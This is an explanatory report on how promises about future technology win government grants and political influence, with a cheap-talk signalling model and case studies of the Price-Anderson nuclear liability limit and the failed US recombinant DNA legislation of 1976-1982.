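# Political influence granted on the strength of expected future technology

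## How an expected technology can bring political influence

Governments sometimes give a company money, legal protection or a voice in policy because they expect its technology to do things it cannot yet do. In April 2015 Arizona's governor signed a law letting residents buy laboratory tests without a doctor's order. The blood-testing company Theranos had sought the change, and was promising to run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. The technology did not work as promised, and in 2016 Theranos voided two years of results from its device.

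It can be reasonable for a government to act on an expectation. Power stations and medicines take years to develop, and a government that waited for proof would often be too late to help or to prepare. In *The rise and fall of promises*, Gaillard and Hachana (2025) trace the Theranos scandal to continuous overpromising, but they also hold that promises foster confidence and cooperation in science. The problem is that the government has to decide before it has the evidence.

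In this report, a forecast is a statement about what a technology will do and by when, definite enough to check later. A promise is a forecast made by someone who is trying to bring the result about and who gains if others believe it. If a fusion company raising money gives a date for the first commercial fusion plant, that is a promise, while the same date from a statistician with no stake in the matter is only a forecast. A grant is whatever a government gives on the strength of a promise. Slippage is the gap between the promised date or performance and the actual one.

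Much of what promoters tell governments is too vague to count as a forecast. Joly (2010), in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, quotes a US under secretary of commerce who told a conference in December 2004 that nanotechnology offered the potential to feed the hungry, let the blind see and lengthen life, so that halting its progress would be unethical. Such a speech can influence a government, but it cannot miss its target because it sets no date or level to reach. The sociologist Beckert (2024) argues in *What Makes an Imagined Future Credible?* that even a definite forecast is not yet true or false when someone makes it, only credible or not. Credibility comes partly from the speaker's rank, expertise and manner of presentation, and a speaker who has all three can still be wrong about the date.

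### Five kinds of grant

The simplest kind of grant gives a firm public money or shifts its risk to the public. Examples are subsidies, loan guarantees, and caps on what a firm must pay after an accident, which cost nothing when passed but may cost a great deal later. An exemption lets a firm do what the law forbids to others, such as selling a product before the usual evidence is available. A law written around the product goes further and changes the rules for everyone to suit one expected technology, for instance by requiring other companies to buy it. Governments can also delay a rival policy, as when a regulator postpones a stricter emissions standard because carmakers say that a much cleaner engine is a few years off. Finally, governments can give whoever promises the technology a seat among those who advise or decide, which can bring influence over decisions well beyond the product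 itself.

Of these, only spending reliably appears in a budget. Postponing a standard lets pollution continue in the meantime, but that harm isn't recorded as a government expense. The kinds also differ in how easily a government can undo them. A legislature can stop an annual appropriation the next year, but it cannot recover the years in which a rule was not in force.

A firm also describes its product differently depending on what it is asking for. Joly noticed that promoters present a technology as brand new to investors, policy-makers and patent offices, but as nothing unusual once people raise concerns about it. Supporters of genetic engineering, for example, called it both the start of a new era and a continuation of what breeders had always done. A firm can use novelty to argue for money and familiarity to argue for exemption from rules, so one that wants both has a reason to make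 both claims. Officials may find either claim persuasive if they hear it alone, but hearing both gives them grounds for distrust.

### What happens when a promise slips

Sociologists have studied how promises about future technology gain influence. *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) examines them at three scales: a single research project at the company Akzo, the rise of membrane technology as a field, and the worldwide race to build high-definition television. Its central claim is that promises turn into requirements, a process called the promise-requirement cycle.

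The process begins with a general promise, such as that a new fuel will replace oil. Once funders and regulators accept the promise, it becomes a volume of fuel per year, which they can plan around. That volume implies a number of plants, and the plants imply a research budget with milestones. Engineers who miss a milestone are then behind schedule, although they had no obligation to produce anything before the promise. At the end of each round, the participants compare results with targets, then strengthen, qualify or drop the promise, and the cycle starts again. Joly describes the same process as a path from several options to one promise, then to a requirement, and finally to an apparent necessity. Alternatives without early support tend to disappear along the way.

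If this account is right, a missed deadline will usually lead to a new date and a narrower target, and support will continue because too many people have built plans on the promise for one miss to end it. Repeated misses will raise doubts, though. *Failed technology futures* (Geels and Smit, 2000) reviews old predictions of how information and communication technology would change traffic and transport, and describes a similar shift from sweeping promises to more modest ones. This is a problem for a government that granted influence on the strength of the sweeping promise, because that influence isn't automatically reduced when the promise is scaled back.

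Political scientists had traced the legitimacy of governments to two sources: inputs, chiefly elections, and outputs, meaning results. In *The exhausted futures of neoliberalism*, Beckert (2020) added promissory legitimacy, the support that a political authority gains from credible promises about the future. For example, a leader can justify a decision now by the prosperity it is expected to bring. Promises stop motivating people who no longer believe them, and an authority that relied on those promises then faces a crisis. Beckert developed the idea from the history of neoliberalism, so applying it to reactors or software extends his argument.

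The two accounts therefore differ on what follows a missed date. On Van Lente's account, the people working on the technology would respond with revisions and patience. On Beckert's, both the firm and the government would lose support, perhaps abruptly. The accounts are compatible if patience lasts as long as somebody can still explain the delay, but neither gives a rule for how long that is. The best available evidence is whether a government renewed the grant with a later date, cut it or repealed it after the deadline passed, and whom the public blamed.

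Joly warns that when agencies and elected representatives advocate a promised technology, the people in charge of the public interest are also promoting it. Officials who have vouched for a technology stand to lose by announcing that it is late, so they have a reason to be patient. Joly also objects to the "hype cycle", a chart from the consultancy Gartner in which every new technology passes through a peak of excitement and then a "trough of disillusionment". The chart makes disappointment look like a natural stage, so nobody has to take responsibility for causing it.

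### Why a legislature cannot simply ask the firm

A legislature that doubts a promise could question the people who know most about the technology, but those people usually work for the firm that wants the grant. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn in this position. Their model deals with cheap talk, meaning messages that the sender gives up nothing by sending and that the listener cannot check when deciding. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the model gives the example of a presidential adviser who favours military intervention but, without disclosing that preference, tells the president that this particular conflict is very serious.

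Suppose a technology merits some level of support between 0 and 1. The firm knows the true level, but the legislature knows only that every level is equally likely (a uniform distribution). The legislature wants to give exactly what the technology merits, and the firm always wants 0.1 more. This difference is the firm's bias, and both sides know its size. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the support given and the support it wanted.

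The legislature cannot trust a firm to report exactly how much influence its technology merits, even if it corrects every report by a fixed amount. If the legislature believed every report, a firm whose technology merits 0.5 would report 0.6 and receive 0.6, the amount it wants. If legislators anticipated this and subtracted 0.1 from every report, the firm would report 0.7 and still receive 0.6.

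A vaguer report works better. Suppose the firm can say only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 0.3. If it says "low", the legislature knows that the merited level lies between 0 and 0.3 and grants the midpoint, 0.15. If it says "high", the legislature grants 0.65, the midpoint between 0.3 and 1. A firm whose technology merits exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both grants, so it does not care which word it uses. Any firm below the line prefers 0.15, and any firm above it prefers 0.65. No firm gains by lying, so the legislature can believe the report.

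The same reasoning locates the line for any bias. Call the line *c* and the bias *b*. A firm exactly at the line wants *c* + *b*, and this must fall halfway between the two answers, *c*/2 and (1 + *c*)/2. Solving for *c* gives

*c* = 1/2 − 2*b*

With a bias of 0.1, the line between "low" and "high" falls at 0.3. With a bias of 0.25, the line falls at zero, so every firm would say "high" and the message would carry no information. A third believable message is possible only if the bias is below 1/12, or about 0.083.

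| Firm's bias | Most messages the legislature can believe | Dividing lines | Reduction in the legislature's average loss, compared with hearing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | none | 0% |

Talk is thus very useful when interests are close, but its usefulness falls quickly as they diverge. An admission of weakness is also far more informative than a claim of strength. With a bias of 0.1, "high" covers 70% of the possible cases, from a technology that merits modest help to one that merits everything the legislature could give. The firm suffers too, because it gets only 0.65 even if its technology merits full support. That gives it a motive to offer a costly signal, an act that would not be worthwhile for someone who did not believe the claim. These figures are also the best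 that talk can achieve. It is always possible that the legislature ignores every message and gives 0.5, which leaves the firm no reason to choose its words with care. Economists call this outcome babbling.

Real legislatures are in some ways worse off than the one in the example. The model assumes that a firm with a poor technology wants less support than a firm with a good one. This is plausible when the firm must invest its own money alongside public money, but much less so when the subsidy is free, because a firm may then want as much as possible however good or bad its technology is. In the lecture's comparison, an employer asks job applicants whether they are good workers and learns nothing, because all of them will say yes. Legislators may also misjudge the size of the bias, which the model treats as known.

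The assumption that the firm knows the truth is even more doubtful. A developer may sincerely believe in a date that turns out to be ten years early. Cheap talk explains deliberate exaggeration but says little about honest optimism, which is better judged by how far similar forecasts missed in the past. However, legislatures have some help that the example leaves out. They can consult a rival firm or an independent engineer, and they may deal with the same company again, so a reputation for exaggeration can hurt it later.

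### Comparing one case with another

Reactors, fuels and blood tests have little in common technically, but the same questions apply to each. Who forecast what, and by when? What did the government grant, and in what form? What check existed at the time, such as an independent estimate, a test the product had to pass or a date on which the law would lapse? What happened to the technology? Who bore the losses from any delay: investors, taxpayers, customers, or people who had no say? The question about checks deserves the most attention, because a reckless bet can succeed and a reasonable one, limited in advance, can fail, so the outcome alone does not show whether the government decided carefully.

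The answers still do not give a failure rate, because people remember failures better than successes. A scandal produces court records, legislative hearings and books. A technology that arrives on time becomes ordinary, and few people go back to ask what its makers had told the government. If firms keep half of their promises, but writers are three times as likely to record a broken promise as a kept one, three quarters of the recorded promises will be broken ones. Business histories can have the opposite bias, favouring founders whose bold claims came true. Well-documented cases are therefore good evidence of how promises win grants and what can go wrong afterwards, but poor evidence of how often things go wrong.

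It is harder to show that a promise caused a political decision than to show that it came first. A legislature that votes money after hearing a promise may have wanted jobs in a particular district, or an advantage over a foreign rival, and might have voted the same way without the promise. Better evidence would be a statute that repeats the promised date or figure, or a record of legislators changing position after hearing it. Political support can also affect whether the promise comes true. Joly points out that a promise may help to fulfil itself, since a technology improves as people invest in it and use it, while neglected alternatives do not. A forecast that came true with public support may therefore be weak evidence of the forecaster's foresight. In Joly's example from farm research, work on genetically modified crops locked out work on agro-ecological methods, and no one can now establish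 how those methods would have done with the same backing.

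## Nuclear power and the temporary liability limit, 1954–1979

In 1954 the US Congress ended the government's monopoly on nuclear reactors and allowed private companies to own them. Three years later it limited how much those companies would have to pay the public after an accident. Congress intended this protection for reactors licensed during the next ten years, and expected a mature industry to find ordinary insurance after that. It has since renewed the law five times, most recently through 2065.

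### "Too cheap to meter"

People predicted great things of atomic energy long before there were commercial reactors. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history of early nuclear regulation, mentions magazine forecasts of atomic cars, home power plants and tiny generators wired into clothing. The best-known prediction came from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated civilian reactors. In 1954 he told science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter".

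People have since disputed which technology Strauss meant. Ordinary reactors split heavy atoms (fission), but the AEC also had a secret programme on fusion, which joins light ones. In 1980 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, argued that Strauss had fusion in mind and could not name it. The evidence favours fission. Thomas Wellock, who wrote the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, found nothing in Strauss's papers to support the Forum's claim, and the speech dealt with fission. When radio interviewers asked a few days later about commercial power from "atomic piles", Strauss repeated the prediction and said he hoped to live to see it come true. By contrast, in 1955 he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

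Strauss had told the science writers that he was speaking for himself, and the power industry did not welcome his prediction. The president of a Cleveland utility called it a myth, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. The prediction also lacked a date or a price, so nobody could have checked it. The companies that went to Congress warned that private reactor building would stall unless somebody else took on the risk of a catastrophe. They weren't offering free electricity, so Strauss's prediction is a poor explanation for the legal protection that followed.

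### The companies' case for a limit

In 1954 Francis McCune of General Electric, which hoped to sell reactors, told Congress that the damage from a severe accident might exceed everything a company or its insurer owned. Engineers thought such an accident very unlikely, but they had too little experience to calculate the odds, and insurers had no claims history from which to set a price. By May 1956 insurers had formed three pools to share the risk, which together offered roughly $60 million to $65 million of cover per plant. Insurers had never made more than $15 million available to any other American industry, but the reactor companies still wanted protection beyond what the pools offered.

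It is hard to tell what the companies would have done without the law. In 1955 the president of Consolidated Edison, the New York utility, told Congress that the lack of insurance would not hold up its reactor. A year later, with legislation under discussion, he said that the company would build the plant but not fuel it. Other utilities said they would not even start. Yet a panel advising Congress had just concluded that lack of insurance would not delay any substantial private work for two or three years, and that federal insurance should be a last resort. According to Mazuzan and Walker, when the first bill stalled in mid-1956, companies assured Strauss that the delay would not impede their programmes, but later that year they again insisted that they needed the law. None of these statements committed the companies to anything, and they would benefit if Congress believed the gloomier ones.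 The fear was more credible in smaller utilities and parts suppliers, which a single large claim could bankrupt.

Congress also considered a bill by Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore to have the government build several prototype reactors itself. The two men feared that Britain and the Soviet Union were pulling ahead. The Senate passed the bill in July 1956, but the House rejected it.

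### How the 1957 act worked

The Price-Anderson Act, sponsored by Melvin Price and Clinton Anderson, became law in September 1957. It required the owner of a large reactor to buy all the private insurance available, then $60 million. If claims exceeded that, the government would pay up to $500 million more. The total of $560 million was also the most that everyone involved, including the reactor's designer, builder and suppliers, could together owe for one accident.

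If an accident had caused $300 million of damage, insurers would thus have paid $60 million and the government $240 million. If the damage had been $900 million, they would have paid $560 million between them, and nobody would have been legally required to pay the other $340 million. Victims would have received about 62 cents for each dollar lost, unless Congress voted more. For the federal cover, the owner of a large reactor paid the government a fee averaging about $90,000 a year.

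The $500 million figure had little basis in engineering. James Ramey, the staff director of the congressional committee on atomic energy, suggested it as the halfway point between zero and a billion dollars. Anderson accepted it because he doubted that Congress would approve an unlimited sum. The AEC had wanted no ceiling because it thought any figure would be arbitrary and might not fully compensate victims. It estimated that a 200,000-kilowatt plant would cause between $180 million and $900 million of property damage if all its radioactive material escaped. Commonwealth Edison was already planning a plant of that size at Dresden, Illinois, so the limit was too low to cover the worst official estimate from the start.

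Holifield had dissented from the 1956 version of the bill on safety grounds. He argued that if "hardheaded insurance companies" would not fully cover reactors, the government should not gamble with the lives of people in nearby cities. The act that passed a year later did make public hearings and an expert committee's safety review compulsory for each power reactor. It also included a sunset clause, a provision that ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

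### Why the deadline did not end the grant

The sunset clause was weaker than it looked because it applied only to new licences. A reactor licensed before the deadline kept its protection for as long as it operated, typically 40 years. Letting the law lapse could still have stopped the construction of new reactors, so each renewal was in effect a vote on whether the country should keep building them.

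Reactors took so long to build that in 1975, two years before the law was due to expire, manufacturers were already demanding contracts they could cancel if the protection ended. In *H.R. 8631*, a White House memo, Cannon (1975) advised President Ford to sign another ten-year renewal. In a report filed with the memo, the congressional committee described the end date as "a device to ensure that Congress will reassess the situation" and denied that it intended to let federal regulation of nuclear insurance end. Ford had vetoed a five-year renewal in 1974, but only because of an unconstitutional procedure in the bill, and Congress then passed a renewal twice as long.

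Representative Teno Roncalio dissented, although he supported nuclear power and accepted a new government-funded study that found catastrophic accidents extremely unlikely. He asked how Congress could expect citizens to believe the study while keeping the limit on liability. The industry was making a version of the double claim that Joly noticed in other fields. It presented reactors as safe enough for the people living near them but too risky for its shareholders. Both claims can be true, since a country may be able to tolerate a one-in-a-million chance of a loss that could ruin a firm. Roncalio's stronger point was that the industry now had about 50 large reactors and was worth $80 billion, whereas it had barely existed when Congress passed the 1957 law.

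| Renewed in | Covers new licences until | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 1977 | Federal cover falls as private insurance grows |
| 1975 | 1987 | Reactor owners begin to insure one another |
| 1988 | 2002 | Total cover rises to about $7 billion |
| 2005 | 2025 | Owners' yearly payments after an accident rise, with inflation adjustments |
| 2024 | 2065 | Forty-year extension |

The reviews improved the law. A 1966 amendment spared victims of a serious release from having to prove fault. The 1975 renewal had a larger effect because it required every owner of a large reactor to contribute up to $5 million per reactor after an accident at any plant. The 80th large reactor received its licence in November 1982, which brought these promised contributions to $400 million. Together with $160 million of ordinary insurance, they reached the old limit of $560 million and left nothing for the government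 to cover. Officials had expected 116 reactors by then, but this part of the law still worked because Congress had tied the end of federal cover to the number of reactors rather than to a date.

The limit stayed, and the intervals between reviews grew. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the AEC's successor as regulator, recommended extending the law by ten years so that legislators could soon reconsider it in light of plant closures and new reactor designs. Congress extended it by forty, so the deadline will not prompt another review for decades.

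The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current rules. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If damage exceeds that, the owners of the 95 participating reactors must pay up to $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a permitted surcharge. They would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so the full sum could take more than six years to arrive. If damage exceeded that total, Congress would decide whether to pay the rest and where to find the money. Reactors below 100 megawatts are outside the shared pool. Their liability is still limited to $560 million, and the government still covers whatever part of that their insurance does not.

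### What the forecasters expected and what utilities built

Reactor manufacturers would not accept unlimited liability for accidents, but for a few years they accepted the risk of construction overruns. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build a complete plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price, and Westinghouse soon made similar offers. Under these "turnkey" contracts the manufacturer paid for any overrun, so a firm that doubted its own estimates would have been foolish to sign. The offers persuaded utilities, and orders rose from six reactors in the 1950s to 88 in the 1960s. But the offers showed only that the manufacturers believed their estimates, not that the estimates were accurate. The two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars on about a dozen plants and then stopped offering turnkey contracts, leaving later buyers to pay whatever construction cost.

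Official forecasts rose with the orders.

| Forecast | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1962 | 40 gigawatts by 1980 | About 52 |
| AEC, early 1970s | Roughly 1,000 gigawatts by 2000 | About 98 |
| Nixon administration's energy plan, 1970s | 40% of US electricity by 1990 | About 20% |
| NRC, October 1975 | 285 reactors by 1989 | About 105 |

The earliest of these forecasts was too low. The large errors came later, when forecasters assumed that a boom in reactor orders would continue. The 1975 figure is striking because it was for only 14 years ahead, and many of the reactors it included were already on order.

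The AEC's figure for 2000 was about ten times too high, and slower growth in electricity demand explains much of the gap. *How the Price-Anderson Act Failed the Nuclear Industry*, a 1990 law journal article, notes that electricity use had grown by 7% a year for over four decades and that the industry expected this to continue. At that rate, demand would have risen about sixfold between 1973 and 2000. Growth fell to 2.3% a year between 1973 and 1976, and at that rate demand would not even have doubled by 2000. Slower growth could account for a factor of roughly three. The remaining factor of about three reflects utilities' choice of other kinds of plant to meet the demand that did appear.

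Cost is the main reason for that choice. Reactors completed between 1968 and 1971 cost an average of $161 per kilowatt, and those completed in 1985 and 1986 cost $2,416. General prices nearly tripled over that period, so the real increase was about fivefold. The early figure understates what reactors cost to build, because manufacturers were absorbing losses on the turnkey plants. Regulation contributed to the rise. New safety requirements could force a utility to redesign a plant during construction, and the delay added interest at a time of high rates. Regulation's share is difficult to isolate because the averages also include the effects of mismanagement.

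Reactor orders were declining before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted in March 1979. Orders had peaked at 41 in 1973, and by 1975 the congressional committee was worried about cancellations of both nuclear and fossil-fuel plants. The accident made recovery less likely. The share of Americans who opposed building nuclear plants rose from 45% in 1976 to 60% in 1979, and regulators added requirements. Between 1978 and 1985 utilities cancelled 75 reactors, 28 of them already under construction. Shareholders and customers bore much of the cost, as they later did for two abandoned reactors in South Carolina.

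### A subsidy or an insurance system?

Critics regard the limit as a subsidy that outlived its purpose. The 1990 article argues that if Congress had let the law expire in 1967, utilities would have had to treat accident risk as a normal business cost, and that shielding them from this pressure harmed safety and the industry's growth. The effect on safety is plausible but probably modest, because the limit never protected a utility from losing its own plant. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, while insurers paid $71 million for public claims and litigation.

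Supporters can point to how well the system handled those claims. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families, who later returned several thousand dollars they had not needed. Victims suing under ordinary law might have waited years and then found the company bankrupt. The industry has also matured in one sense, since it supplies about a fifth of US electricity and large reactors have not relied on the federal layer since 1982.

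Both sides are partly right, because they describe different parts of the law. The private policies and the owners' shared pool are real insurance that the industry pays for. The subsidy comes from the limit on liability. Arceneaux and colleagues collected plant owners' own estimates, which put the off-site costs of the most extreme accidents at between $6 billion and $57 billion. The system could then pay $13.4 billion, so in the worst case victims or taxpayers would have borne about three quarters of the loss. Such an accident is very unlikely, so the subsidy's expected value is small, but nobody knows the probability well enough to calculate that value reliably.

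People still disagree about whether companies would build and run reactors without a liability limit. Companies have told Congress at successive renewals that they would not, and Congress has never tested the claim. Japan offers some evidence that they would, since it built more than 50 reactors under a law that shields suppliers but sets no limit on what an operator owes. But the Fukushima accident of 2011 caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, and the operator could not pay without help from the Japanese government.

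## Genetic engineering and the federal law that was not passed, 1976–1982

Unlike the nuclear industry, which Congress protected by passing a law, the first genetic engineers benefited because Congress did not pass one. Early in 1977 most people involved expected a federal statute on gene splicing, and members of Congress introduced some sixteen bills over several years, but none became law. Meanwhile, biologists told legislators that the technique would bring new medicines, vaccines and crops, and that it was much safer than some of those biologists had feared in 1974.

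### Guidelines that did not bind companies

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined from different organisms. By the early 1970s biologists had enzymes that cut DNA at particular places and leave "sticky" ends, which attach to other pieces cut in the same way. They could put a spliced piece into a bacterium, which copies it whenever it divides and may also make the protein that the new gene codes for. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut, so people worried that an altered strain might escape from a laboratory and start an epidemic.

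In 1974 a group of biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of this research, adopted those rules provisionally and issued detailed guidelines in June 1976.

University scientists who broke the guidelines could lose their grants, but a company that took no federal money faced no such penalty. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other agencies compelled the few private laboratories in the field to comply. But in a memo from early 1978, a House subcommittee aide wrote that the reason for a bill was the need for enforceable rules outside NIH-funded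 research (Zimmerman, in *The Recombinant DNA Act*). The memo is probably more accurate, since companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly were still submitting their plans to NIH voluntarily around 1980.

### Why people expected a statute

Pressure for a law grew out of local disputes. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a crowded hearing on experiments at the city's universities and suspended the work until early 1977. A federal committee chaired by the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, then recommended legislation. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* describes a stormy public meeting at the National Academy of Sciences in March 1977, by which time people assumed a law would pass and were arguing about its contents. The Academy's president, Philip Handler, disliked officials deciding what scientists could study, but he conceded in his annual report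 that legislation was inevitable and perhaps desirable.

Senator Edward Kennedy introduced the Carter administration's bill on 1 April 1977. He told the Senate that people were concerned less about present benefits and risks than about uncertain future ones. He also thought the bill left several questions open, including whether a commission with many members from outside biomedical research should make the decisions. By summer the Senate bill included such a commission, and the House had a milder bill.

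| Bill | Who would regulate | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Administration bill, April 1977 | Secretary of health, education and welfare | A licence for each laboratory and registration of each project |
| Kennedy's Senate bill, summer 1977 | An 11-member presidential commission, including six people who had never worked in biological research | Licences and federal inspectors |
| House bill, summer 1977 | The secretary, advised by a 17-member committee with a majority from outside DNA research | Licences, with inspections that local committees could carry out |
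| Interim House bill, early 1978 | The secretary | NIH safety rules for everyone for two years, with a $5,000 civil fine |

One of the 1977 bills set fines of up to $10,000 a day, and the other allowed fines of up to $50,000. But as Zimmerman pointed out, nobody in Congress disputed that the NIH guidelines would be the safety standards. The arguments were about who would enforce them, how much paperwork they would involve, and whether towns and states could add stricter rules.

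The bills' potential supporters disagreed about preemption, the overriding of state and local law by federal law. Universities wanted strong preemption because they feared a patchwork of local bans, while environmental groups lobbied against it. For the same reason as the universities, many researchers who disliked federal regulation were prepared to accept a mild federal law as protection from city councils. Their fear of local rules may have been excessive. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* credits the guidelines written by a citizens' board in Cambridge with helping to make the city a world centre of biotechnology.

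### The campaign against the bills

In the summer of 1977, scientists at two research conferences in New Hampshire signed protests against the bills, 137 at one and 140 of the 164 participants at the other. Sullivan reported in *Legislating the Laboratories*, in the New York Times, that the signers of the second protest argued that nobody had found any sign of actual danger and that regulation could deprive society of improvements in health, farming, industry and environmental protection. Other opponents compared the bills to Stalin's suppression of genetics. Sullivan thought the comparison questionable, because Congress was trying to decide what was safe rather than what was true.

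New evidence suggested that the research was less dangerous than feared. Laboratories mostly used a strain of *E. coli* called K12, and Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama had bred a version too weak to multiply outside special laboratory conditions. In July 1977 Sherwood Gorbach of Tufts University reported to Fredrickson that about 50 specialists at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, had unanimously agreed that adding foreign DNA to K12 in the laboratory could not turn it into an epidemic germ. Tests on human volunteers also suggested that the strain could not establish itself outside the laboratory.

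Drug companies also had objections, and by November 1976 the Washington Post was reporting that the industry wanted the federal rules changed. One of its concerns was secrecy. Fredrickson's committee had proposed a national register of experiments, with safeguards for "proprietary interests". When Fredrickson presented *An Overview of the Role of NIH and Other Federal Agencies*, a critic, Francine Simring, singled out that phrase as an opening for industry. The administration's bill contained no such safeguard. In the *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements*, the health department's patent lawyer warned that everyone, including privately funded researchers, would have to register projects before starting them, and that their plans would then have only unpredictable protection under freedom-of-information law.

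A voluntary system suited the companies better than a federal law, and around December 1977 the Commerce Department held a meeting to discuss one. The NIH advisory committee later reviewed companies' plans and had to decide when to close those reviews to the public. The companies' interest in this outcome doesn't show that they brought it about. The scientists' part in the campaign is much easier to trace.

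### Somatostatin in the Senate

In early November 1977 scientists told a Senate subcommittee that bacteria had made a human hormone. A California group had built an artificial gene for somatostatin, a small hormone found in the brain, and put it into *E. coli*. The bacteria produced the hormone in an inactive form, attached to a larger protein, and the researchers cut it free with a chemical. The work took place in Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco. Genentech, the company Boyer had co-founded the year before, paid for it under contract.

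Time's *Scientists use bacteria to make a human hormone* called the testimony strong support for the view that the benefits of gene splicing far outweighed its dangers. The result was much better evidence than the promises legislators usually hear, because it had already been achieved and other laboratories could check it. It made bacterial insulin look feasible, but it had little bearing on when insulin would reach patients and almost none on vaccines or crops. It also gave legislators no evidence about whether an altered bacterium could spread.

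The same round of hearings brought the scientists some embarrassment, because senators heard in the same month that the technique worked and that a leading laboratory had broken the rules. Earlier in 1977 researchers at the same university had cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier molecule that NIH had approved but not yet certified. They destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier. In May their laboratory directors announced the result at a press conference without mentioning the breach, which became public only when the journal Science reported it in September. Cook-Deegan regards the breach as inadvertent at first, and the forbidden carrier was safer than the permitted one.

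### Which argument did more

There was no reason to license gene splicing unless it carried a special hazard, whether or not it ever produced a medicine. If the hazard was real, the prospect of plentiful insulin was a reason to continue the work carefully, which a licence would have allowed. A forecast of benefits could make delay seem more harmful without showing that the rules were unnecessary.

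The order of events also suggests that the lower estimate of hazard mattered more than the promised benefits. The House and Senate bills of 1977 acknowledged the potential benefits in their opening sections, so their sponsors had accepted them and still proposed licences. The main change that summer was in expert opinion about K12. The somatostatin announcement came late in the session, after amendments had already slowed the bills in committee.

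New evidence about the hazard does not fully explain why the bills failed. The historian Susan Wright's 1994 book, *Molecular Politics*, has a chapter on the bills titled "Derailing Legislation", which includes a section treating biomedical research as an "affected industry". In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016), she argues that pressure from governments, companies, scientists and parts of the public settled the matter, rather than the resolution of technical problems. The Falmouth meeting supports her argument to some extent, since its unanimous finding concerned one weakened strain, while the bills covered recombinant DNA in any organism.

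People closer to the events give more credit to the system that NIH built. LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH advisory committee and wrote the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, describes a committee that met in public, published its records and added more members from outside science in late 1978. On this account, Congress could leave the field alone because a workable substitute for a law existed. But Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) also treats scientists' belief in their right to regulate themselves as the central theme of the controversy, which brings him closer to Wright.

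Two facts are hard to explain by the new evidence alone. Early in 1978, months after Falmouth, NIH director Fredrickson endorsed the interim House bill as the most promising solution yet, so he evidently did not think the hazard was so small that a law was pointless. The government also kept binding rules for university scientists while leaving companies free to do the same experiments, which it would have had no reason to do if safety had been the only consideration.

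Britain had similar scientific evidence, but its advisory group included trade unionists who represented laboratory workers, and its policy differed from American policy between 1976 and 1978. After that, worries about foreign competition outweighed the unionists' reservations, and the two countries' policies converged. Commercial forecasts may therefore have influenced the later relaxation of the rules more than the failure of the bills in Congress.

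Zimmerman blamed the bills' failure on administrative detail, many amendments and "sheer inertia". He had helped to promote the legislation and may have underestimated the opposition to it, but his explanation fits the outcome. Once fewer people were frightened of gene splicing, supporters of a law had less reason to settle their quarrel over local rules. The bills failed without a deciding vote, and without any committee having to conclude that the technique was safe.

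### What followed

The FDA approved human insulin made by bacteria in 1982, five years after the somatostatin hearing. A genetically engineered hepatitis B vaccine followed in 1986, and commercial crops in the 1990s. The National Library of Medicine reports that three decades of research had not inadvertently produced any new epidemic pathogen, as people had feared it would. NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1979 and then rapidly in the early 1980s. Walters estimates that the episode delayed research by two or three years at most, and thinks the caution was reasonable given what people knew in 1975.

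Insulin was one of the easier promises to keep. Doctors already knew what it did, which patients needed it and roughly how much to give, so bacteria only had to provide a new source. Promoters also expected genetic engineering to transform drug discovery, which proved much harder.

Nightingale and Martin (2004), in *The myth of the biotech revolution*, compared several measures of the drug industry's output with its research spending and found that output had not kept pace. They concluded that biotechnology was spreading slowly and step by step, as earlier technologies had, and that many expectations were "wildly optimistic". According to BioEdge, a bioethics news site, their explanation was that companies had picked the easiest targets first. Hopkins, Martin and colleagues (2007) reached a similar conclusion in a longer study of the same title, which covered technology, clinical practice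 and organisation. They also called the idea of a revolution a misleading basis for policy, because it exaggerates how fast and how far things will change.

According to industry figures, American drug companies' research spending rose from $1.5 billion in 1980 to $22.4 billion in 2000, about fifteenfold before adjusting for inflation. Yet applications to sell entirely new medicines fell from 50 in 1995 to 30 in 2004.

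Defenders of the industry preferred to count biotechnology drugs separately. Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News (2007), a trade publication, reported that the FDA approved 127 of them from 1982 to 2005, about four a year through 2000 and 11 a year over the next five years. EBSCO, a publisher of reference databases, puts the total above 600 by 2022, but it may count more kinds of product. Evens, who has collected industry data for 25 years, calls the revolution "alive and well".

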